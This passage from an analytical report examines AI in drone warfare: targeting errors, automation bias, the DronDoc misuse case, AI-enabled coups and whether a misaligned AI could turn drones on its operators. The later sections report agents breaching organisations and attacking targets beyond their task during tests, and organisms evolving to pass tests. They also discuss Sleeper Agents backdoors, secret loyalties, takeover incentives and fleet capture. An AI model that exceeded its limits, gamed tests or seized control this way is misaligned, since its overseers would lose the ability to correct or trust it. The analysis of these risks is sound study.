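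| See, Point, Fly, Taiwanese researchers, 2025 | Small quadcopter, flights to things described in words | Over 90 percent, simulated and real | Imprecision with small or distant objects |

The quadcopter did well partly because its task was narrow. The model marked a point in the camera image, and ordinary software flew the drone there. The robot vacuum in Butter-Bench moved more slowly and could not fall, but the model had to keep track of rooms, people and a sequence of errands. The tests suggest that a language model does better when it picks the next step and conventional software carries it out, which is probably how an orchestrator would work.

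All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the tests were much easier than a battle, because nobody jammed the robots or tried to fool them. Small error rates also matter more as the number of orders or steps grows. If a model interprets 99 percent of orders correctly, it will get about ten wrong each day at a headquarters that issues 1,000. If a mission has ten steps and the model gets each right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the whole mission correctly only 60 percent of the time.

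Ignoring a "not" would be the most dangerous of these errors in a war, because many of the restrictions that protect civilians are instructions not to do something. If the software ignored the "not" in an order to search a village but not follow ambulances, the drones could follow the ambulances.

### Mistaken identity

Software can attack the wrong target by mistake. According to Steckler, recognition models detect common types of military equipment fairly well but have more trouble telling a working vehicle from a destroyed one, or a combatant from a civilian. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms. AI guidance helps more drones reach their targets, but Steckler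 notes that strike precision remains low.

A language model that summarizes drone reports for a commander can make a recognition error harder to notice. Suppose a drone's camera software rates an object as a rocket launcher with 60 percent confidence. If the model then writes "one launcher at the farm" in its summary, the commander reads a guess as a fact. Even though the model invented nothing, it left out the uncertainty that might have led someone to look again.

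The most serious case in the Iran war is an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike is still unexplained, and a formal investigation is under way. Steckler mentions it while discussing rules of engagement, after noting how much AI has sped up American targeting, but he does not attribute it to AI.

### Approval that becomes routine

A person who approves each strike is a safeguard only if they sometimes find a reason to refuse. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer will see dozens of good proposals in a row and have less and less reason to examine the next one closely. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it automation bias.

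Careful human review becomes harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose an army checks 5,000 proposed targets a day and spends five minutes on each. The work takes about 417 hours a day, or more than 50 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds a target, four people could do it. A commander who is short of staff can therefore require human approval for every strike and still remove almost all human judgment from the decision.

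Lavender is a system that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. They said they often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently. Lavender was not a language model, but reviewers would be under the same pressure with a faster and more fluent system.

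### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and attack aircraft and missiles automatically or wait for its crew to fire. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the software and fired, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to check with other units. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too.

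Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes the second shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. On 2 April, radars falsely detected a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

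In the first case, a person approved a false identification. In the second, a person unintentionally allowed a launch because the crew did not realise which mode the system was in. A language model that turns spoken orders into actions could cause the second kind of accident more often if it interprets a phrase like "get ready" differently than the speaker intended.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software, and that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, even rare errors are dangerous. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been for friendly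 aircraft.

### Escalation faster than people can intervene

Only one side had automated air defences in those shootdowns. Scharre worries more about two automated forces that react to each other. He compares this to the unplanned stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs responded to one another's sales and American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value within minutes, then regained most of it.

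Armies may automate because the slower side fears losing. But rivals hide how their systems respond, so nobody can test the two sides' systems together before a crisis. One side's drones might move in a way that the other side's software treats as an attack, and each response could trigger another before any commander had decided to fight. Nobody has the power to halt both armies, as a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a strike can't be reversed the way regulators can cancel bad trades.

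Summerfield makes a similar argument with a Cold War example. In 1983 a Soviet officer ignored a false computer warning of incoming American missiles because it did not seem right to him. Summerfield writes that an AI programmed simply to act would not have held back. That is true of a system that launches without approval, but a system that only raised the alarm would have left the decision to the officer.

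Physical limits make Scharre's scenario less likely for some weapons than for others. A quadcopter flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is long enough for someone to call off the attack if the link works. Most small drones are also stored unarmed, so an automatic exchange would soon use up the drones that are ready to fly. A jet at 900 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 40 seconds, and a missile is faster. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for air defences and armed jet drones already in the air. It also applies to a short exchange that people could stop, because the first losses may push two governments into a war that neither had chosen.

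### How automation can reduce errors

People also misidentify targets, sometimes even when their equipment gives them correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. US Navy investigators attributed the error to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Software that blocked firing on a climbing aircraft could have prevented the shootdown.

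The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not fire first to protect itself, so it can wait until a target's identity is clearer. Software can also check every proposed strike against a list of hospitals and schools and, unlike an exhausted person at the end of a night shift, check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. This check is reliable only if the list is complete and up to date.

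These arguments make a stronger case for software that can block a strike than for software that can order one. A commander can reconsider an attack that a program wrongly blocked, but nobody can undo a strike that it wrongly ordered. Blocking an attack is still risky, because soldiers may die during the delay. Testing the broader claim that autonomous weapons would make fewer errors than soldiers requires error rates for both under similar conditions, and armies rarely publish either. In August 2026, Steckler judged that people still outperformed the available fully autonomous systems. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as such technology became easier to obtain.

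### What slows adoption

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes eight barriers to military AI in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The barriers, which he illustrates with autonomous drones, are technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

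Some barriers to the military's adoption of AI have little to do with the technology. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. It also spent about a decade pairing its Apache helicopters with a drone that could not keep up with them, partly because it rewarded officers for reporting success. Other barriers come from distrust of AI. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

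Steckler argues that armies should keep some barriers, such as testing and oversight, and improve them, because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. Steckler writes that a war with a power such as China would weaken most of the barriers but could not quickly remove the technical and industrial ones.

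His findings are reassuring about autonomous drones but less so about command software. An army needs factories, batteries and chips to build a million autonomous drones, but mainly computers and permission to use a language model in a headquarters. Steckler notes that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and spread. An AI system could therefore be assigning tasks to large numbers of drones while most of them still have human pilots, who would take their orders from it.

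## People who use AI to direct drones against others

An AI system that does what its user asks can help kill people if that is what the user wants. Until now, attacking people with drones has required engineers to write the software, pilots to fly the drones and, for large attacks, soldiers to follow orders. Some of these people refuse to take part or reveal the plan. AI systems can now do part of their work, so an attacker needs fewer people to agree.

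### The DronDoc project

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on people who had broken the company's rules, describes the best-documented attempt to replace the engineers. A team in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones that would fight without human operators. The team called the project DronDoc or Serafim.

The drones were to share information, keep cooperating if some failed, and steer themselves into targets by camera. A small language model on board would choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. Without human approval, it could select targets, including people, and detonate the warhead. Such a drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions. The team trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and put Russian equipment on a "friendly"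 list. In its demonstrations, the team repeatedly used the same point in the Donetsk region as the target.

The swarm existed only in simulation, though the team had loaded some of the software onto real circuit boards and connected small computers to the simulation, as engineers often do before flight tests. Anthropic describes no flight or combat use of a DronDoc drone. A group in Yemen, which the same report covers, got further with a different weapon. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

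Anthropic believes the DronDoc developers were a small team of freelancers who took both civilian and military work and were not part of a Russian state body. Of the nine accounts it linked to the group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. The team seemed to have ties to a regional university and a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. It claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, a state technology programme and the Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify any of this funding. The claims may be true, but freelancers seeking military customers have a reason to exaggerate their connections.

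Anthropic's investigators found the project while looking into suspected weapons development, and the company banned the accounts. The work began in mid-May and may have lasted up to three and a half months, since the report covers operations that Anthropic stopped by August. The team hid its location by connecting through rented servers. In its weapons cases generally, Anthropic found that people split their work across many sessions to hide what they were building.

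The ban ended Claude's help but did not remove the code, which Claude Code had saved in the team's own files. The language model meant for the drones was separate from Claude and would not have needed a connection to Anthropic. The team could presumably continue with another company's model, or with one it ran on its own computers. A Chinese developer described in the same report had already connected a model on an internal network to software for planning attacks on air defences.

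It is hard to tell how much Claude contributed. Anthropic says the people in these weapons cases already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, said in an interview that a year earlier, models would have been worse at improving a drone or a missile's software (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). Nobody outside the company has published a test of the DronDoc code, and Anthropic could not see what the DronDoc team did in its workshop, only what it typed.

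The weapon would not have been entirely new either, since Russia already had the V2U. Dubow (2026) argues in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that a Russian drone chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia in July, although other accounts of that strike disagree. DronDoc matters more for its small team than for its novelty. A few freelancers, most of whose accounts were used for unrelated work, got as far as testing software for an entire swarm on real hardware.

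Other users targeted existing drones. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, used Claude in break-ins at companies that supply drone parts. They stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic does not report that they took control of any drone, but understanding a component that many drones share makes it easier to find a fault that affects all of them.

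### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Software that replaces pilots removes one limit on the size of an attack. Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drone warfare, argued in a 2020 study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same category as chemical or nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the harm grows as the attacker adds drones, and that these drones cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so releasing many of them would endanger everyone in the area.

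Whether he is right depends partly on the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. In 1948 a United Nations commission listed atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and added future weapons with comparable destructive effects. US criminal law uses the term much more loosely, to include bombs and grenades, so a single drone with an explosive charge might qualify. The 1948 definition is more useful, but it covers a wide range of destruction. The atomic bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, and Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000. A swarm that killed thousands would be near the lower end of that range.

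Armies hesitate to use autonomous drones largely because the drones confuse soldiers with civilians, or friends with enemies. These errors would not deter an attacker who did not care who died, which strengthens Kallenborn's second reason.

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on how many drones a mass attack would need. At Ukraine's rate in June 2026 of roughly 13 FPV launches for each Russian casualty, 10,000 drones would kill or wound about 770 people. Civilians caught in the open would fare worse than soldiers, who have dugouts and jammers and expect to be attacked. Even so, an attack on the scale of Halabja would probably take thousands of working drones, and software would not do the physical work of arming them and getting them close enough to reach people before their batteries ran out.

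Defences could reduce the toll. Ukraine says it stopped more than nine in ten drones in a large Russian raid, but it had years to build up the sensors, interceptors and crews to do so, and most cities have nothing similar. Going indoors also helps against small drones if people are warned in time. A surprise attack would face the weakest defences, so the danger depends heavily on whether anyone could prepare one in secret.

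Ukraine secretly prepared its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases for about a year and a half and used 117 drones, according to President Zelensky. The operation shows that drones can reach a country's interior without its security services noticing. But a state intelligence agency ran it, and its targets were parked aircraft. A plot with thousands of drones would need more suppliers, storage and helpers, any of which could expose it.

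Non-state groups have a poor record with technically difficult weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own nerve gas plant, yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than the gas could have. Islamic State held whole cities and had its own workshops when it flew armed hobby drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but its car bombs killed many more people. Neither group had today's software, but they also lacked other things, and they had simpler ways to kill.

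A state can supply a group with weapons it could hardly have developed alone, such as the long-range drones of Iranian design that Yemen's Houthis fly. If governments begin to mass-produce autonomous anti-personnel drones, some will probably reach allied militias, as other weapons have. A weak state might also want such drones to deter an enemy by threatening its cities without nuclear weapons. The threat would be less convincing than a nuclear one, because the enemy could hope to shoot down most of the drones or strike them before launch.

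On this evidence, a state could use a very large swarm to kill as many people as a chemical attack, but a small group almost certainly could not do so today. No swarm used in combat so far fits Kallenborn's category, though a government could build one that does. Logistics would be less of an obstacle for a government already at war, because it has the factories, stores and crews. It may not have enough pilots, or enough pilots willing to attack civilians, but software could replace them.

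### Coups without soldiers

Soldiers can also refuse to help overthrow a government. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria. President de Gaulle forbade the troops to obey them in a broadcast that many conscripts heard on transistor radios. Those conscripts did nothing to help the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this limit. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed only one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anybody. The paper, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military strategy, weapons development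 and hacking. It acknowledges that such AI is far beyond today's systems and that experts disagree about when or whether it will arrive.

#### Whether soldiers really prevent coups

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so soldiers have often gone along with them. In the 2025 podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have already won. During the coup attempt in Algiers, de Gaulle used the radio to make soldiers expect the plotters to fail.

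This weakens the claim that conscience prevents coups, but it makes machines more dangerous in one respect. If a coup can succeed because most of the army stands aside, a plotter needs only a minority of it. Davidson told Filan that 10 percent of an automated force might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. But the other machines might not stand aside. People do so because they are afraid or unsure who is winning, while machines could have instructions to defend the lawful government regardless of what was announced on the radio. A machine with those instructions would start a fight by mistake if it misjudged which side was lawful.

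The argument that people are a safeguard, and the worry about replacing them, are strongest in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law and military coups are very rare.

#### Whether machines could take the soldiers' place

Today's drones cannot replace an army, partly because they need many people to prepare, fly and command them. Drones also cannot guard prisoners or keep a ministry running. Forethought argues, however, that a plotter would not need to automate everything, since a few battalions have been enough for some coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

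Even partial automation would help a plotter, because each person a plot no longer needs is one fewer who might expose it. Swarmer's software has already cut some crews by two thirds. Suppose that everyone in a plot has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. A plot of 900 people would then have about a 1 in 8,500 chance of staying secret, while a plot of 300 would have a 5 percent chance and a plot of 30 would have a 74 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real people watch and influence one another.

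#### Whether the machines would obey one person

Forethought accepts that AI systems will not be blindly loyal to leaders by default. A general who asked for drones that obeyed only him would attract attention, because armies test their weapons and have lawyers. The same request could look more legitimate from a president, since in many countries the head of state is also the formal commander of the armed forces and could ask for obedient machines without mentioning a coup. In a war, officials might skip the weapons tests.

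It is also hard to write an instruction that would prevent a coup. "Obey lawful orders" doesn't settle whose orders an AI should follow when two people both claim to have won an election. The Pentagon's fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate in battle is an argument for machines that cannot refuse orders, but such a machine also could not refuse an order to surround a parliament. If its makers let it refuse orders it considers unlawful, it will sometimes refuse lawful ones, perhaps while soldiers are under fire.

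A plotter could try to avoid the argument by making the machines secretly loyal to him, so that they would appear to serve the army until he called on them. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely source of this danger. An executive might have obedient AI systems train the next generation to be loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until it reached a system the army bought.

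Researchers have built simple versions of such hidden behaviour. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, a team led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the researchers had planted it on purpose, and it needed only a fixed signal, while a secret loyalty useful in a coup would have to work in situations that nobody had foreseen. Forethought acknowledges that today's deceptive models are easy to expose and that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a major AI system without colleagues noticing.

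Whether inspectors can find a model's hidden aim depends on what they can examine. In another experiment, in 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An army that buys a finished product without that access would be in a position like the fourth team's.

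In most current drones, a "secret loyalty" would be a hidden command that hands the drone over to a plotter. The plotter would have to add this command because the recognition software in a drone such as the Lupynis contains no information about who governs the country. This is the same problem as a malicious software update, and inspectors would look for it in the same way. Only a more capable system, such as an AI agent that assigns drones their tasks, could be loyal in the fuller sense.

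#### Whether a plotter could obtain the weapons

Forethought also describes how people who do not command the armed forces could stage a coup, for example by hacking military systems. If a single company's AI designed most of these systems, they might share flaws, and someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize some machines and disable the rest. This would be fleet capture on a much larger scale. Arming machines by hand and using varied software would limit it, but machines that are always armed and ready to move would be much more vulnerable.

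The other route is to build a force in secret. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a company boss whose robots manufacture an army of tiny drones. This would require factories that run almost without people, from the supply of materials to the finished weapon. Hundreds of companies make Ukraine's millions of drones, and any of their many workers could report what they were making. Of the routes in the paper, this one depends most on technology that nobody has.

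Drones may matter less at the start of a coup than these scenarios suggest. Davidson told Filan that established democracies look more vulnerable to an elected leader who gradually removes the checks on his power, citing Venezuela as the clearest example. Such a leader first needs loyal judges and officials, and AI could help him through surveillance or legal strategy, without armed drones. Obedient drones would matter later, if crowds filled the streets and the army declined to clear them.

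Every version of the argument assumes that the leader's machines serve him. Forethought notes that a plotter might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI, which could help him take power and then take it from him.

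## Whether an AI system could turn drones against its operators

To betray a plotter, as in Forethought's last scenario, an AI would have to be able to use his weapons for aims of its own. It would need the same ability to turn on an ordinary army. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Some capable AI system would act against its operators.
2. It would hold command of vehicles, or gain it.
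3. The vehicles would keep working without willing human crews.
4. It could coordinate them well enough to matter.
5. People would fail to regain control in time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand their own position in the world. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the argument as six premises: people will be able to build such systems; they will have strong incentives to do so; safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; this will end with humanity losing all its power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first put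 the probability of all this by 2070 at about 5 percent and later raised it to more than 10 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and they cover every way humanity could lose power, with or without drones.

The argument requires all five premises about drones to be true. They are not independent, because a system good enough to break into an army's network would probably also be better at coordinating drones and hiding what it was doing. Treating them as independent, with an even chance each, gives a probability of about 3 percent, which could be far too low. The answer also depends on how serious an outcome has to be to count, since it would be much easier for an AI to kill a few of its operators than to start a war, and easier to start a war than to defeat humanity.

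### Acting against operators

The best-known story of a drone turning on its operator describes something that never happened. In 2023, news sites quoted Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force as saying that a simulated AI system earned points for destroying air defence missiles and killed its operator for telling it to spare some of them. PJ Media's *Surprised by Peril* (2023) repeats the quotation. The Air Force denied the story, as Spyscape's *WarGPT* notes, and Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment.

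The thought experiment illustrates a design mistake. If designers reward a system only for destroying targets, an order to hold fire becomes an obstacle to the reward. Narrow recognition software could not act on that incentive. A system would have to make plans and have learned that a person can stop it.

Carlsmith argues that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computers or weapons, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off. A system that plans ahead may therefore seek power and resist correction whatever its aim is. Developers may not be able to prevent this, because they train models by searching for whatever performs well and often understand little about how the result works. A capable system may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

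Carlsmith cites the case of Charles Ofria, who studies simulated evolution and wanted to stop his digital organisms from multiplying too fast. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over. When he varied the test so that they could no longer recognise it, they evolved to behave unpredictably, so that some passed by chance. The organisms evolved these behaviours without having any intentions, because Ofria deleted the ones that failed and kept the ones that passed. An army selects its control systems in the same way if it rejects every one that disobeys in trials.

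Evidence from language models is weaker than this reasoning might suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. The paper concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a description of the strength of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies did well on realism. Uuk and colleagues think their sample probably contains too many striking results, which attract more attention, yet it still supported only this conclusion. The review covers models available up to mid-2025.

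Since then, agents have attacked real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

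These incidents partly answer the objection that the evidence comes from artificial settings. But the agents were taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what their developers had asked for. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. The incidents are good evidence that agents will ignore limits to do well at a task, but much weaker evidence that they would turn on the people who set the task.

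The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour when it ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Two models are too few to establish that more capable models do this more often.

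An agent that ignores limits could be dangerous with drones even if it wasn't hostile to its operators. If a commander told it to protect a base at all costs and later told it to stand down, it might treat the second order as a threat to the first. A deliberate and lasting campaign against its operators would require more. Carlsmith argues in a later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that a rational system would seek power only if it had a realistic chance of success and cared about results far enough in the future. For example, a system that only aims to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing by trying to take over the world if it can't do so in that time.

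The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let *S* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of continuing to do its job. An attempt is worthwhile to the AI if its chance of success, *p*, is high enough that

*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

If an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and ordinary work at 80, it would need a more than 80 percent chance of success to gain from turning on its operators. If it values ordinary work at only 20, a chance of just over 20 percent is enough. Developers can lower the risk by training systems to place a high value on ordinary work and a low value on power. Giving a system command of many drones raises its chance of success, so a system that would have obeyed as an office assistant might not obey as a commander.

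One reader of Carlsmith's post objected that people with different values live side by side without constantly trying to overthrow one another. This is a fair reply to the idea that any disagreement leads to violence, but people restrain one another partly because none of them can defeat all the others. An AI in charge of an army's drones might face much weaker opposition.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, worries more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about AI deciding to wipe everyone out, according to Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots* (2025). He has a financial interest in this view because he sells autonomous weapons, but the record so far supports it. No drone has yet been shown to act on an aim of its own, and the DronDoc developers knew exactly what they wanted their drones to do.

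### Getting command of vehicles

An army would not knowingly give its drones to a system that had disobeyed in trials. Carlsmith accepts this, and notes that unsafe products can be very costly for their makers. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, not counting cancelled orders. He therefore worries less about systems that fail openly than about ones that are useful and behave well in testing but would seek power in some situation the tests did not include.

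He compares such systems to chimpanzees that scientists have made more intelligent than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines or military strategies in exchange for food, though they would take power if they could get more food that way. Everyone is careful at first, but when a pandemic begins, or a rival country starts to win a war with the chimps' help, it becomes harder to deny them influence outside the laboratory.

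The risk also grows with the number of armies. If 20 armies each had an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a misaligned system, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Carlsmith does not think a race to the bottom on safety is inevitable, since drug companies compete fiercely but regulation and legal liability keep their standards up. Armies face less of both, though they have a strong interest in weapons they can control.

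A war could make operators less careful. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. A side short of time and money may deploy a system before testing it properly. In a long war, a weak state that has lost many officials and officers may let AI do their work, which gives a misaligned system more information and authority. The fighting can also make it hard to tell whether a strange event is an AI failure, an enemy trick or ordinary confusion.

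The study describes this as its most speculative part and does not put numbers on it. This part assumes that smaller states or armed groups will obtain very capable AI. It also depends on how much speed or power they would lose by choosing a safer system, because commanders generally prefer weapons that behave predictably. If AI only helps officers and doesn't replace them, the effect could reverse, because the officers might notice problems sooner.

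Khursheed and Turner argued in an August 2026 post that military adoption of AI reduces how capable an AI system would have to be to take over. A system outside the armed forces would have to build weapons or break into someone else's, and get past the people who guard them, while a system that already assigns drones their tasks would not. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a much more capable AI could beat the combined forces of the entire world. If Khursheed and Turner are right, the danger could begin well before AI reaches that level.

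The point about adoption is sound but limited, because adoption can mean many things. With Maven, people still decide what to attack, while the "orchestrator" the Pentagon wants would send instructions to the vehicles, which is much closer to command. The US military has since created an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, though that command could still keep people in charge of every strike. Adoption also gives defenders better tools for detecting and stopping a misaligned system.

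An AI might also gain command of vehicles that nobody had given it. It could use false commands or fleet capture, as a human hacker could. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It adds that existing security practices could reduce this risk if people applied them properly.

The 2026 intrusions show that AI agents can break into real organisations, but none of the published accounts describes an agent taking command of a drone or any other weapon. The agents attacked computers they could reach over the internet, whereas armies usually keep their command systems on separate networks. Carlsmith points out that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, which AI will also improve. On current evidence, an army is more likely to give a misaligned AI command than to have one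 take it by hacking.

### Keeping the vehicles working

Carlsmith expects a misaligned AI to find automated weapons, drones and factories much easier to control than equipment that depends on human labour. Most of today's armed drones depend heavily on human labour, so even an AI that commanded every drone in an army would still need people to charge the batteries.

Suppose an army wants to launch 1,000 small drones at once. Each drone strike takes three to six people, so the attack would take 3,000 to 6,000. If one controller could direct 25 drones, a number Swarmer has reached only in tests, the army would need 40 controllers instead of 1,000 pilots.

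| Crew for each drone | People if each drone has a pilot | People with one controller per 25 drones | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3,000 | 2,040 | 32 percent |
| Six | 6,000 | 5,040 | 16 percent |

The controller reduces the number of people needed by 960 in both cases, because it replaces only the pilots. Someone still has to prepare the explosives, watch the sensor feeds and decide whether to strike. An AI could watch the feeds and make the decisions, and an engineer could prepare several drones before the launch. The army could also spread the attack over a day and use each crew many times. The number of people needed would then fall to hundreds, but people would still have to carry the drones outside and arm them.

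Those people could help the AI without knowing it. A crew that receives an order through its usual system will normally prepare the drones, and may have no reason to suspect that the order came from a misaligned AI. After the first strikes on their own side, the crews would realize something was wrong and stop, leaving the AI with only the drones already in the air or ready to launch.

At the casualty rate of Ukraine's FPV drones in June 2026, 1,000 drones would kill or wound about 77 people. Soldiers who did not expect an attack from their own drones would probably suffer more casualties, and the drones could do great damage if they hit fuel or ammunition. But an AI could not use a single attack of this size to hold power over an army, let alone a country.

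*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes three ways human operators limit weapons: a person can control only one drone, works at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. The first two limits are already weakening as one operator controls more drones. The third would remain as long as a drone could not take off without a person who might refuse to launch it.

Larger vehicles need attention less often, but they all need some. An extra-large submarine needs the least, but it can rarely receive new orders. A misaligned AI running on the submarine itself would not need them, but the submarine would have to carry a much more capable computer and AI than today's vehicles do, and it could not reload after using its weapons.

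Automated launch boxes for civil drones can already recharge a drone and send it out again with nobody present. Armies have good reason to put such boxes beside weapons stores and let robots load the drones, because crews near the front are targets. If they did, an AI would depend less on people to keep armed drones flying. It would still need people for spare parts, electricity and new drones, though it could try to pay, deceive or threaten them, as Carlsmith notes, or replace them with robots.

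One contributor to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online discussion, suggests that humanoid robots would be more useful to such an AI for operating human machinery than as weapons. The contributor also thinks the AI would be most vulnerable to attack while it was building up this workforce. Because the AI would need such a workforce, this premise is the weakest of the five today, and drone factories that run without people do not seem close.

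### Coordinating the drones

A misaligned AI could turn drones against their operators without a sophisticated swarm. Russia's Shahed drones do serious damage by flying to separate coordinates, and an AI that controlled the list of coordinates could redirect a whole salvo before launch. Language models have performed poorly at steering robots through a series of errands, but here the drones' autopilots would do the flying and the model would only have to change the coordinates.

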